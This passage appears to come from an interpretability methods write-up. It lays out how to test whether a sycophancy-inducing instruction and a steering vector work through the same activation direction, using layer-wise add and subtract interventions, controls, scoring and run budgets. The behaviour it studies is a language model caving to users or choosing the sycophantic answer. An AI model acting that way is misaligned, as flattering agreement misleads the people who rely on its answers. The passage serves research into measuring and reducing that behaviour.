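Before using the two parts, researchers should add the whole shift to the run without the instruction. If this doesn't reproduce the behavior, the model still needs to read the instruction in later layers, and researchers shouldn't expect either part to work alone at this layer. Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test with an average shift. The eight dialogue turns raised caving from 0.22 to 0.69, and adding the average shift from those turns at one token and one layer raised it from 0.18 to as much as 0.62. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different sets of questions.

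If the whole shift works, there are four interventions to run at each layer:

| Starting run | Change | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | Add s | Whether the shared part is enough to cause the behavior |
| Without the instruction | Add r | Whether the remainder is enough |
| With the instruction | Subtract s | Whether the instruction depends on the shared part |
| With the instruction | Subtract r | Whether the instruction depends on the remainder |

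Adding s to the plain run and subtracting r from the instructed run give exactly the same activations at the chosen layer and tokens. But the results can differ, because later layers in the instructed run can still use the instruction and restore what the subtraction removed. The difference between the two results shows how much the instruction still affects the output through later layers. Heyman and Vandeputte likewise recommend changing one layer at a time in an otherwise prompted run to understand what a prompt does at that layer.

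The change has to cover every token after the instruction. If researchers change only the last token, the question's tokens still carry the instruction's effect, and later layers can copy it from there.

In the example, removing the remainder r could do more damage than removing the shared part s simply because r is longer (8 versus 6). Researchers should therefore repeat each intervention with a random vector of the same length as the part it replaces. Random vectors often have very little effect, so a stricter control is the shift from an unrelated instruction, such as one asking for a formal tone. Researchers should first remove any component of that shift along the steering vector, then scale what is left to the same length. They can also scale s and r to equal length and compare them directly.

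Multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic option are the easiest way to measure the effect, because you can read the model's probability for that option without generating a response. Free responses are also worth testing at a few layers, with separate scores for sycophancy and coherence, because an intervention that only garbles the text could otherwise look as if it had removed the sycophancy.

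The results are easiest to compare as shares of the instruction's effect. Suppose the model picks the sycophantic option 30% of the time without the instruction and 70% of the time with it. These made-up results are for one layer:

| Intervention | Sycophantic answers | Share of the instruction's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add s | 58% | 70% restored |
| Add r | 36% | 15% restored |
| Subtract s | 50% | 50% removed |
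| Subtract r | 62% | 20% removed |

Here the shared part has a much larger effect than the remainder, although it is shorter. If the rows for s and r were swapped, agreement would still be 0.6, but most of the instruction's effect would come from outside the steering direction. The shares don't have to add up to 100%, because later layers can respond to the two parts together differently than to each one alone. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports a similar test that transplanted only the part of a difference that lay along the steering direction.

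The shared part, s, tends to be longer at layers where agreement is high, so adding it could have the largest effect where agreement peaks for that reason alone. Comparing layers therefore also requires repeating the test with s scaled to a fixed fraction of each layer's typical activation norm, as Raj did for steering vectors. The scaled test shows where the model responds most strongly to the shared direction, whereas the unscaled test shows how much of the instruction's effect that direction accounts for at each layer.

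The steering vector should be split in the same way, into a part along the prompt-induced shift and a remainder. If the remainder changes the answers and the part along the shift does not, the prompt and the vector work differently despite their agreement in direction.

With 32 layers, 200 questions, and two controls for each of the four main interventions, the multiple-choice version takes 76,800 short runs. Testing every fourth layer on half of the questions, then the layers around the largest effect on the other half, takes far fewer. Using new questions in the second round also keeps a chance result in the first from inflating the estimate of the largest effect.
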